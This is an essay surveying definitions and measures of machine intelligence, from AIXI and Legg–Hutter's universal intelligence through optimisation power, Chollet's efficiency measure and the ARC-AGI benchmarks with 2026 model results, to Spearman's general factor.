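No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$. To find the shortest description of an environment, you would have to run all the shorter programs to see whether any produces it. Some of those programs never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. So even if you keep finding shorter descriptions, you can't always know when you have found the shortest. $\Upsilon$ depends on $K$ for infinitely many environments, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation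 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as "only asymptotically computable" and concede that this makes a practical test hard to build.

A definition can be useful even if nobody can compute it. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check this completely. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The same argument counts against Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test.

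A tester could approximate this measure by generating environments at random and replacing $K$ with a computable alternative that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does something similar with letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m), and it has given sensible results when people have taken it. However, it tests only whether someone can see a pattern, not whether they can act on it.

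A lookup table much like Block's machine could also come close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version of $\Upsilon$ in which later rewards count for less in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A finite table can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on this version if it stores AIXI's moves for enough of the early turns and then repeats the same action forever.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

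Even if someone could calculate $K$, its value would depend on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments. The first has a complexity of 3 bits and therefore a weight of $2^{-3} = 1/8$. The second has a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of $2^{-5} = 1/32$. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.6 and 0.9.

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{8} + \frac{0.1}{32} \approx 0.116 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.6}{8} + \frac{0.9}{32} \approx 0.103$$

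A is more intelligent. But another reference machine could have a shorter program for the second environment than for the first, just as some programming languages make certain tasks easy and others awkward. If the two complexities change places, then

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{32} + \frac{0.1}{8} \approx 0.041 \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.6}{32} + \frac{0.9}{8} \approx 0.131$$

B is now more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. Even without a full swap, shortening the second environment's program from 5 bits to 4 would put B ahead, because A scores higher only if the first environment has more than 8/3 times the weight of the second.

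Any universal computer can run another one's programs if it first loads an interpreter, so changing the reference machine changes $K$ by no more than the length of an interpreter. But $K$ is in the exponent of an environment's weight, so a 100-bit interpreter can change that weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

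Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Suppose AIXI is built for some ordinary reference machine, and consider an environment where its first action leads to no reward for ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable, and a reference machine can be chosen to give it 99.9 percent of the total weight. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. By a related construction, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some reference machine.

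AIXI also behaves badly if it uses a rigged machine for its own calculations. In a second construction, AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from some arbitrary policy will end all future reward. It therefore follows the policy and never learns that this belief is false, unless its prospects become so poor that it has little to lose. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly. AIXI would stick to it, even though random guessing would get half the bits right.

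The same problem doesn't arise for pure prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that for a predictor of computable sequences, changing the reference machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. A predictor eventually overcomes a bad start because it sees the right answer after each mistake, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), making AIXI explore more can reduce the problem. But whoever calculates $\Upsilon$ still has to choose the weights, however much the agent explores.

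The obvious response is to ban rigged machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but a ban requires a definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to identify a privileged set of machines by how easily each can simulate the others, but the mathematical solution he needed does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short interpreter to run programs written for some standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the rule excludes less than one might hope, because a machine rigged to keep AIXI on a fixed policy until its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. Limiting interpreters in both directions would be stricter but would still require a standard machine.

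These worst cases show that the value of $\Upsilon$ depends on the reference machine, though they don't prove that sensible choices of machine would give different rankings of the agents anyone wants to compare. If two people disagree about A and B because they use different reference machines, the formula can't settle who is right.

### No free lunch, except in some worlds

A better-known result raises the same difficulty. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that all search methods do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. For a small example from prediction, suppose a program sees the first two bits of a three-bit string and guesses the third. There are eight such strings, and for each pair of first bits, one string continues with 0 and one with 1. Every rule for guessing is therefore right for exactly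 four of the eight strings.

The researcher Bruce Edmonds concluded from the no free lunch theorem that universal intelligence was impossible. Under that theorem, all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give environments equal weight. But their measure then depends on the unequal weights, which a reference machine has to supply.

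A more promising reply is that our world doesn't contain all possible problems in equal numbers. Objects keep their shape, most regularities persist from one day to the next, and simple patterns are common enough to make learning useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) makes the related point that no-free-lunch theorems rule out cognition only in a universe of maximum disorder. If we weight environments by how often they occur in our world, agents that exploit these regularities do better than agents that don't.

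Weights that reflect life on Earth answer the theorem, but they favour agents with built-in knowledge of Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system would drive far better than AIXI, though it would do far worse at almost anything else. Favouring built-in knowledge may be what we want from a practical measure, but it means giving up on comparing all possible agents without favouring any species or place.

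Facts about the world also don't determine which goals to count. A falling cup obeys the same physics whether an agent is rewarded for catching it or for letting it smash. In Legg and Hutter's framework, those are two environments, and we can't work out how much weight each should have by studying how cups fall. Oldenburg and colleagues object that the weights presuppose that we can compare all environments on one measure. We can always do this arithmetically, but facts about our world provide only part of the reason we need to accept one set of weights over another.

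### Optimisation power

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that begins with a single outcome. Almost every way of arranging the atoms in a Toyota Corolla, *Optimization* (2008) observes, produces something that isn't a car, so whatever process made the Corolla must have hit a very small target. To find out how small, rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and count those at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

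$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as preferred}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

An agent that gets the best of 1,024 possible outcomes has exerted $-\log_2(1/1024) = 10$ bits of optimization power. Getting the second best of eight is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. An outcome worth 20 bits is in about the top millionth of possible outcomes.

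The evaluator has to supply a preference order. If the agent's preferences were reversed, the best of the 1,024 outcomes would become the worst, all 1,024 would be at least as good as that one, and the agent's power would be 0 bits. People can state their preferences, but an evaluator has to infer those of an unfamiliar machine from its behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson objected that we could explain any behaviour as optimisation if we were free to choose the preferences. Yudkowsky answers that the preferences must help us predict what happens next. After a lottery draw, anyone can say that the lottery "wanted" those six numbers, but this wouldn't have helped anyone pick them beforehand.

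The evaluator must also supply a measure over outcomes, a rule for how much each one counts in the fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the probability that each outcome would have happened by default, for example if the agent had done nothing. If the best of the 1,024 outcomes would have happened half the time anyway, achieving it takes 1 bit instead of 10. One commenter on the essay argues that finding the right default is practically the whole problem. Once we know that a taco is more likely to turn up in Berkeley than in a desert, we already know most of what we wanted to know about how hard it is to get one.

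A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly perfect or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries several ways of including the size of the differences and finds problems with each. In one version, adding a terrible outcome to the list can push an agent's score towards zero, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

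Even with an agreed ranking and measure, hitting a small target isn't the same as being intelligent. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave good counterexamples. In one, a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can suddenly achieve far more than Einstein. In another, a program must output ten million identical bits. Only two of the $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible outputs succeed, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a beginner could write the program in a minute. Composing a pleasant song of the same length is much harder, but it scores fewer bits because more outputs count as success.

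Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the solution at once, and that it would be extremely hard for someone who had to try outputs at random. That is true, but seeing the solution at once is the sort of thing most people mean by intelligence. He also defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits, so his definition again depends on the range of tasks and raises the question of how to weight them.

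To account for efficiency, *Optimization* suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. This is meant to explain why natural selection seems stupid by human standards even though it produced butterflies, which we can't make. Natural selection took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms to do it. Legg and Hutter take the opposite view. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

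Hanson thought the division made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky largely agreed. He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second is probably much better designed. A random search needs about $2^{40}$ tries, or roughly a trillion, to hit a 40-bit target, and about a trillion times as many to hit an 80-bit target. Doubling the number of random tries gains only one bit, whereas the second mind gains 40 bits from twice the operations.

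Resources also come in several kinds, so the evaluator needs exchange rates between time, memory and energy before dividing by all three together. Market prices would provide some, but they only reflect the judgement of traders, and another mind might value memory quite differently. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* calls the division "handwaving" and concedes that Yudkowsky may have to settle for "a partial ordering among intelligences", in which only some pairs of minds can be ranked.

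### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject adding up performance to rank systems on a single scale. They do so because there are a great many possible goals and environments, a system can do well in some and badly in others, and they see no correct way to list them all, let alone weight them.

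They apply this to people as well. Humans can't function at the bottom of the sea or inside the Earth's crust, detect electric fields in water, or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. We seem generally intelligent partly because we judge intelligence by the tasks and environments that suit us. A dolphin that tested us in its own environment could misjudge our intelligence in the same way.

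Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" AI systems and expect machines to have what they call strange intelligence. An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles ours, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. AI systems lack our bodies and evolutionary history, so they are likely to combine superhuman skill with errors that hardly any human would make, sometimes within a single domain.

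The critics' main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier badly misclassifies it. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took such failures as evidence that classifiers only appear to learn the real concepts. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply to the critics that humans have optical illusions, and that nobody treats these as proof that we lack general intelligence.

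How much an odd error should count depends on how often the system will face that kind of input. Adversarial images hardly matter for sorting holiday photos, but they matter a great deal for a security camera because an intruder has a reason to look for them. This supports the view that intelligence is relative to an environment, but it also means that a critic who cares about security can reasonably give a lot of weight to an error that would matter little elsewhere.

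The image classifiers in these studies are also old, and the general argument doesn't show that machines will stay worse than people at anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely than AI that outperforms us at virtually everything, because its architecture differs from ours. But a different architecture is only a reason to expect a different profile of abilities. If humans scored 0.6 on each of two tasks and a machine scored 0.99 and 0.7, the machine would be very uneven but still better at both.

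### When reasonable weightings agree

In that case the choice of weights doesn't matter, since every weighted average puts the machine first. The harder test is a system that is better at nearly everything. Suppose system A beats system B by 0.2 on 95 tasks out of 100, and loses by 0.6 on the other five. With equal weights, A is ahead by $0.95 \times 0.2 - 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.16$. If $w$ is the share of the total weight that goes to the five tasks, B comes out ahead only when

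$$0.6w > 0.2(1 - w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.25$$

Someone who prefers B must therefore give a quarter of the weight to five tasks in a hundred, making each count more than six times as much as each of the others. There could be a good reason for this if the five include, say, telling truth from falsehood, but without one the choice looks like special pleading.

A critic might argue that real general intelligence has no gaps, so each system should be judged by its worst result rather than its average. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for formulas in which serious incompetence at an important task lowers the total. But a rule that counted only the worst result would also give humans a score near zero, because of the hundred digits of pi. To avoid this, the critic would have to say which tasks are important, which again means choosing weights.

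So Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no single number is privileged, but we can still compare many systems. We can call one system more intelligent than another when every reasonable weighting ranks it higher, and decline to rank the two when reasonable weightings disagree. By this rule, people are more intelligent than Deep Blue. An agent that remembers its last two moves is also more intelligent than one that remembers nothing, since it can exploit every pattern the other can and more. Agents A and B from the two-environment example have no definite order. People will disagree about which weightings are reasonable, but this rule requires much less agreement than choosing an exact set of weights would.

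The rule works only for a limited range of environments. Leike and Hutter prove that if all computable environments are included, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, some environment gives the first agent the maximum reward from then on and the second agent nothing, and another does the reverse. For example, a thermostat would beat AIXI in an environment that rewarded behaving like a thermostat. The comparison between people and Deep Blue therefore depends on leaving out most such environments, or at least giving them very little weight.

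Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call a limit of this kind anthropocentric if people chose it to suit themselves and then presented the result as intelligence in general. The limit is harmless if people state it openly. An employer or a government can ask which system does better at the work people do, in the places where they do it, and the answer will be true regardless of what other species would prefer.

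Within such a range, how often reasonable weightings disagree depends on the systems being compared. If the systems ranked in the same order on every task, every weighting would give that ranking, and a single scale would lose very little information. If each system excelled at something different, almost every comparison would depend on the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a linear scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", so this part of their case is a claim about test scores. Even strong correlations would not answer the objection of AI researcher François Chollet that skill at tasks, however many, is not intelligence.

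## Intelligence as learning, adaptation and prediction

Chollet (2019) objects in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that we can't judge a system's intelligence from what it can do unless we know how it acquired that ability. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, and whatever made that possible would have helped with many other things. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to engineers who wrote the rules it follows. In that case, Chollet argues, the intelligence on display is the engineers' own, as Block argued of his machine's programmers.

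Built-in knowledge and training data are both ways to "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it. A program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough samples, it could master any game for which people can generate unlimited data, but it would be useless at everything else.

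Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. Even if nobody had beaten it, its results wouldn't have measured how quickly it could learn another game.

### Two learners with the same score

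Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. In his set-up, a system practises a task and then produces a "skill program", which faces new situations alone. Intelligence belongs to the system that produces the program. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

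- $T$ is a task, and the scope is the range of tasks that the evaluator has chosen to count.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it.
- $C$ is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. Courses that fail add nothing.
- $P$ stands for priors: the share of the information in the shortest adequate solution that the system already had at the start.
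- $E$ stands for experience: the relevant information that practice offered and the system didn't yet have, measured against the same solution. If the system fails to absorb something, it counts again next time.
- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution still missing after we combine the starting system with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice. (Chollet's prose calls this the share "explained", but his formula gives the remainder.)

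Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 of those bits, so $P = 0.2$, and a set of practice games supplies the other 800. The quick learner absorbs everything in one pass, so $E = 0.8$. The slow learner absorbs 200 bits on the first pass, 200 on the second and 400 on the third. The three passes offer it 800, 600 and 400 bits that it doesn't yet have, or 1,800 in all, so $E = 1.8$. Both end up playing equally well. If $GD$ is 0.5 and the other terms are 1, then

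$$I_{\text{quick}} = \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.5 \qquad I_{\text{slow}} = \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 1.8} = 0.25$$

A third player with the whole program built in has $P = 1$. It has nothing left to work out, so $GD$ and its score are both 0. Block's machine would score zero for the same reason, however well it conversed. Chollet's definition depends on what was inside the system before it began, so it is not a functional account.

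Like universal intelligence, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity and has the same drawbacks. The evaluator also has to choose the scope and the values. Chollet accepts this and rejects a single absolute scale, because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people can very quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of thumb based on going to the farthest point. He would compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people, with both starting from similar knowledge.

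The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but reasonably questions whether the whole everyday notion reduces to it. A doctor who recognises a rare disease at a glance may be learning nothing, yet most people would call the diagnosis intelligent, whereas Chollet would call it skill. He doesn't claim to have the one true definition, and in Carnap's terms he gives up some similarity to ordinary usage in the hope of a more fruitful concept.

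### From puzzles to games

Chollet published a test along with the definition. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) contains 1,000 puzzles, each with about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets three attempts and no credit for a partly correct answer.

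The puzzles don't rely on language or schooling. They assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, along with the basics of number and geometry. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. In the formula's terms, he was trying to hold $P$ and $E$ roughly fixed and keep $GD$ high. But he admitted that he hadn't measured the generalisation difficulty of any puzzle or shown that ARC scores predicted anything else. He expected public contests to expose any shortcuts.

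The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The best contest entry that year scored 24 percent (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, four teams passed 85 percent and the winner scored 91.25 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

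The foundation suspects that leading models had in effect been trained for both sets. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This doesn't show that the model had seen the answers, but it does show that the model had learned the format, which is already more prior knowledge than the test was supposed to allow.

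ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. If a typical successful human finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the level score is $(h/a)^2$, up to a cap. A system that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Calculation between moves does not affect the score.

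The designers also tried to define novelty. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

At the launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

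In a run that scored 98.6 percent, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and on average it used about half as many. That median includes only people who finished the level, so it is harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally uses about as few actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more even when they won. The claim that AI systems have skill but can't acquire it efficiently is therefore no longer true for games of this kind.

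This doesn't settle how Astra would score on Chollet's formula. Counting actions captures some of the experience in $E$, but nobody has measured how much of the solution Astra already had before its first move. A model trained on an enormous amount of text and code may start with far more than core knowledge. Many of the human players must have played video games before, so they had a similar advantage.

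Efficiency also has to be measured in some unit. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold. The survey treats this as support for Chollet's definition, but the finding comes from an analysis of cost, while his formula measures efficiency in terms of information. He mentions efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions.

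### Where a system ends

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting, so more reasoning at each move evidently didn't make up for losing the earlier reasoning.

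OpenAI had already raised this problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. The company was puzzled, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context tripled the score. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always tests a model together with its technical set-up, and ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

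A shared harness makes sense for comparing different companies' models. For a comparison with people, though, the adapter seems fairer, because the human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move. The same argument doesn't justify every kind of help. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote a maze solver and then a program to predict moving patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

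Under Chollet's formula, the boundary of the system could be drawn anywhere, as long as everything inside it counts as prior knowledge ($P$). A general-purpose memory contains nothing about the games, so including it hardly changes $P$. A harness that researchers write after studying the games contains some of what they learned. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

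Many systems fall between these cases. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an openly available model and run without internet access. The system tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. It scored 75.56 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, with no training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices. Some, such as compressing the model to fit the hardware, add no knowledge of the games. But the routine of testing guesses and recording the results is a method of inquiry, and the designer deserves part of the credit for it.

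Someone who thinks intelligence is a property inside the model could say that the standard harness merely kept it from showing. On a functional account, 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the scores of two different systems that share a model. Both views are coherent, but a score means little unless the evaluator specifies which system produced it.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove a system had reached that standard. It maintained this position after Astra's result, even though executives at Nvidia and OpenAI were saying that AGI had arrived (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). The benchmark's games have a fixed format, deterministic rules and definite goals, but much of what people learn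 to do has none of these.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. This was a reason not to dismiss models when they scored badly, and it is also a reason not to read too much into their high scores now.

ARC Prize has been consistent about what this test would prove, but it describes the gap between AI and human ability as a moving target and plans new tests as models improve. If a new test replaces each one that machines pass, no single test can show when AGI has arrived. To determine that, someone would have to say in advance what range of skills would be enough.

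### Adaptation and novel goals

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has to cope with situations its knowledge doesn't cover, and it has too little time and memory to consider every possibility. People and all real machines have limited knowledge and resources. A program that sorts lists doesn't qualify as intelligent, because it already has a complete method and enough resources to run it. AIXI doesn't qualify either, because its resources are unlimited.

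Wang's definition is also easy to satisfy to a small degree. A short program that remembers which of two buttons last gave a reward adapts with very little knowledge and memory. Wang can accept this, since intelligence is a matter of degree under the definition, but how to measure that degree remains a difficult question.

In their 2024 paper *Defining intelligence*, the psychologist Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals successfully, through perception and cognition in humans and through computation in machines. They concluded that the AI systems of the time showed achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, because developers trained them on tasks much like those in the tests. The word "maximal" also matters for the two harnesses. If intelligence is the best a system can do, a test that discards the system's reasoning will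 underestimate its intelligence.

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence through adaptation, and in 2025 he proposed thinking of AGI as an "artificial scientist". A scientist has to decide what to investigate, design experiments and learn from limited evidence, which requires much more than solving puzzles set by someone else. Bennett offers this as a standard for AGI. It would be too demanding as a definition of intelligence in general, because most people never make a scientific discovery.

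All of these definitions require the system to face something new, but outsiders rarely know what a company has trained its models on. Failing to find a task in the training data is weak evidence that the task was new, unless someone can search all the data. Psychologists who test people have an easier job because they know roughly what most ten-year-olds, for example, have met at home and at school.

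An evaluator can guarantee that a task contains a new fact by choosing that fact at random. Suppose a game has 16 colours, and the evaluator picks one at random to be deadly. No training data can contain the answer, so the player has to get those 4 bits of information from experience. But the player may already be familiar with the idea that touching a certain colour ends the game. Showing that a task requires a new idea is much harder than producing a new fact.

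Wang's definition is the easiest to apply when training data is secret, because random facts are enough to force some learning. Gignac and Szodorai require the goal itself to be new, which an evaluator without the data can sometimes disprove but rarely prove. Chollet measures novelty against the system's starting state. For a trained model, this state includes everything it has retained from training, so in principle an evaluator doesn't need the data. In practice, companies often keep their models' parameters secret, and no one could calculate the required quantities from them even if they were public. Chollet therefore relies on private tests, which guarantee that developers haven't seen the exact tasks, though a model may still have practised very similar ones.

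Bennett's standard has an advantage here, because nobody can have trained a model on the answer to an unsolved scientific problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was new, which is strong evidence that the model wasn't just recalling an answer, though it could still have combined methods it already knew. The proof also doesn't show how efficiently the model learns, as the model's low score on simple games that same month suggests.

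### Prediction and what it is good for

Another family of definitions identifies intelligence with the ability to predict. Prediction is useful for almost everything else on the list, because it lets someone plan by foreseeing the results of different actions and learn by noticing when a prediction fails. According to Chen, the suggestion by David Knill and Alexandre Pouget that brains work by weighing probabilities inspired the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how living systems organise themselves. Prediction is also easy to test in both people and machines, and language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text.

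But a good prediction only helps someone who knows how to use it. Suppose two people correctly judge that there is a 30 percent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella causes each of them 1 unit of inconvenience, and getting soaked causes 5. Going without an umbrella therefore has an expected inconvenience of $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$, so they should both take one. If one of them leaves it at home because rain is unlikely, that person has made a worse decision from the same prediction.

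Chen compares six kinds of definition and considers prediction the most promising, but finds that it doesn't adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. In January 2026, Chen therefore proposed the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Chen calls the second ability "gainability" and divides prediction into spontaneous and reactive kinds, aiming to explain creativity, learning and planning as well.

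The addition deals with the umbrella case but brings back problems that a pure measure of prediction avoids. If two investors foresee that a share will double, one with $1 million to invest gains 10,000 times as much as one with $100, without being any more intelligent. A prisoner may foresee everything but be unable to act on it. To measure ability rather than opportunity, an evaluator would have to give both predictors the same resources and options. The evaluator would also have to know their goals, because someone who enjoys walking in the rain gains nothing from an umbrella. A single score would again need weights, this time for accuracy and for each kind of benefit.

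ARC-AGI-3 also shows why predicting and benefiting are hard to separate. A player can't predict what a control does until it has tried the control, so it has to choose actions partly for what it can learn from them. A system that only predicts what comes next in a recording of someone else's game doesn't have to make that choice.

Testing a model on future events guards unusually well against the risk that it saw the answers in undisclosed training data. A model may predict the next word of a famous speech because it has seen the speech many times, but it cannot have trained on next month's news. Some future events are routine, however, such as tomorrow's sunrise, which can be looked up in an almanac. An evaluator would learn more from events that simple statistical methods forecast badly, such as the outcome of a close election or a new experiment, and would need a great many of them to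 tell good judgement from luck.

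## The general factor in human test scores

A single scale loses less information when different abilities are closely correlated, and in people they are more closely correlated than one might expect. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also do better than average at arithmetic, repeating strings of digits and imagining how a shape looks when rotated. When a large group of people takes a varied set of mental tests, every pair of tests correlates positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) call it perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology.

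Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but people disagree about what causes it. The single inner property proposed by the unified-essence account is one possible cause among others.

### Spearman's schoolboys

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, studied boys at a preparatory school. He used their ranks in classics, French, English, mathematics and musical ability, and tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. All the measures correlated positively, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between pitch and music.

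The correlations also fell into an order. Classics had the highest correlations with the other subjects, followed by French, English and mathematics. Even musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with an ear for pitch (0.40). Spearman wrote that the numbers in his table always get smaller across each row and down each column. That is very nearly true, though mathematics has a lower correlation with pitch (0.45) than with music (0.51), which comes after pitch in the table.

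He explained the order by supposing that every activity depends partly on something common to all activities and partly on something specific to that one. An activity that depends heavily on the common part will then correlate well with the others. After correcting for errors of measurement, he estimated that the common part accounted for 99 percent of the differences between boys in classics, but only 19 percent of the differences between children in judging weights. He concluded that all intellectual activity shares "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". The phrase in brackets is a large concession, because it allows that the common part may be several functions. He declined to discuss in that paper what the function was.

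The pitch results came from only 22 boys, and at a village school with 24 children Spearman's correction produced a correlation of 1.01, which is impossible for a true correlation. He had tested the correction by having a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the formula raised this to 1.00, which was right because both had aimed at the same series of bands. The method could work, but 24 children were too few to show that two abilities were identical. Later studies with far larger samples confirmed the positive correlations.

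### Loadings, tetrads and dice

Spearman later turned the ordering into a sharper test. Suppose that a person's score on test $i$ is

$$z_i = \lambda_i\, g + s_i$$

where $g$ is the general factor, $s_i$ is specific to that test, and the loading $\lambda_i$ is the test's correlation with $g$. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, mental rotation 0.6 and digit span 0.5. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, and the full set is:

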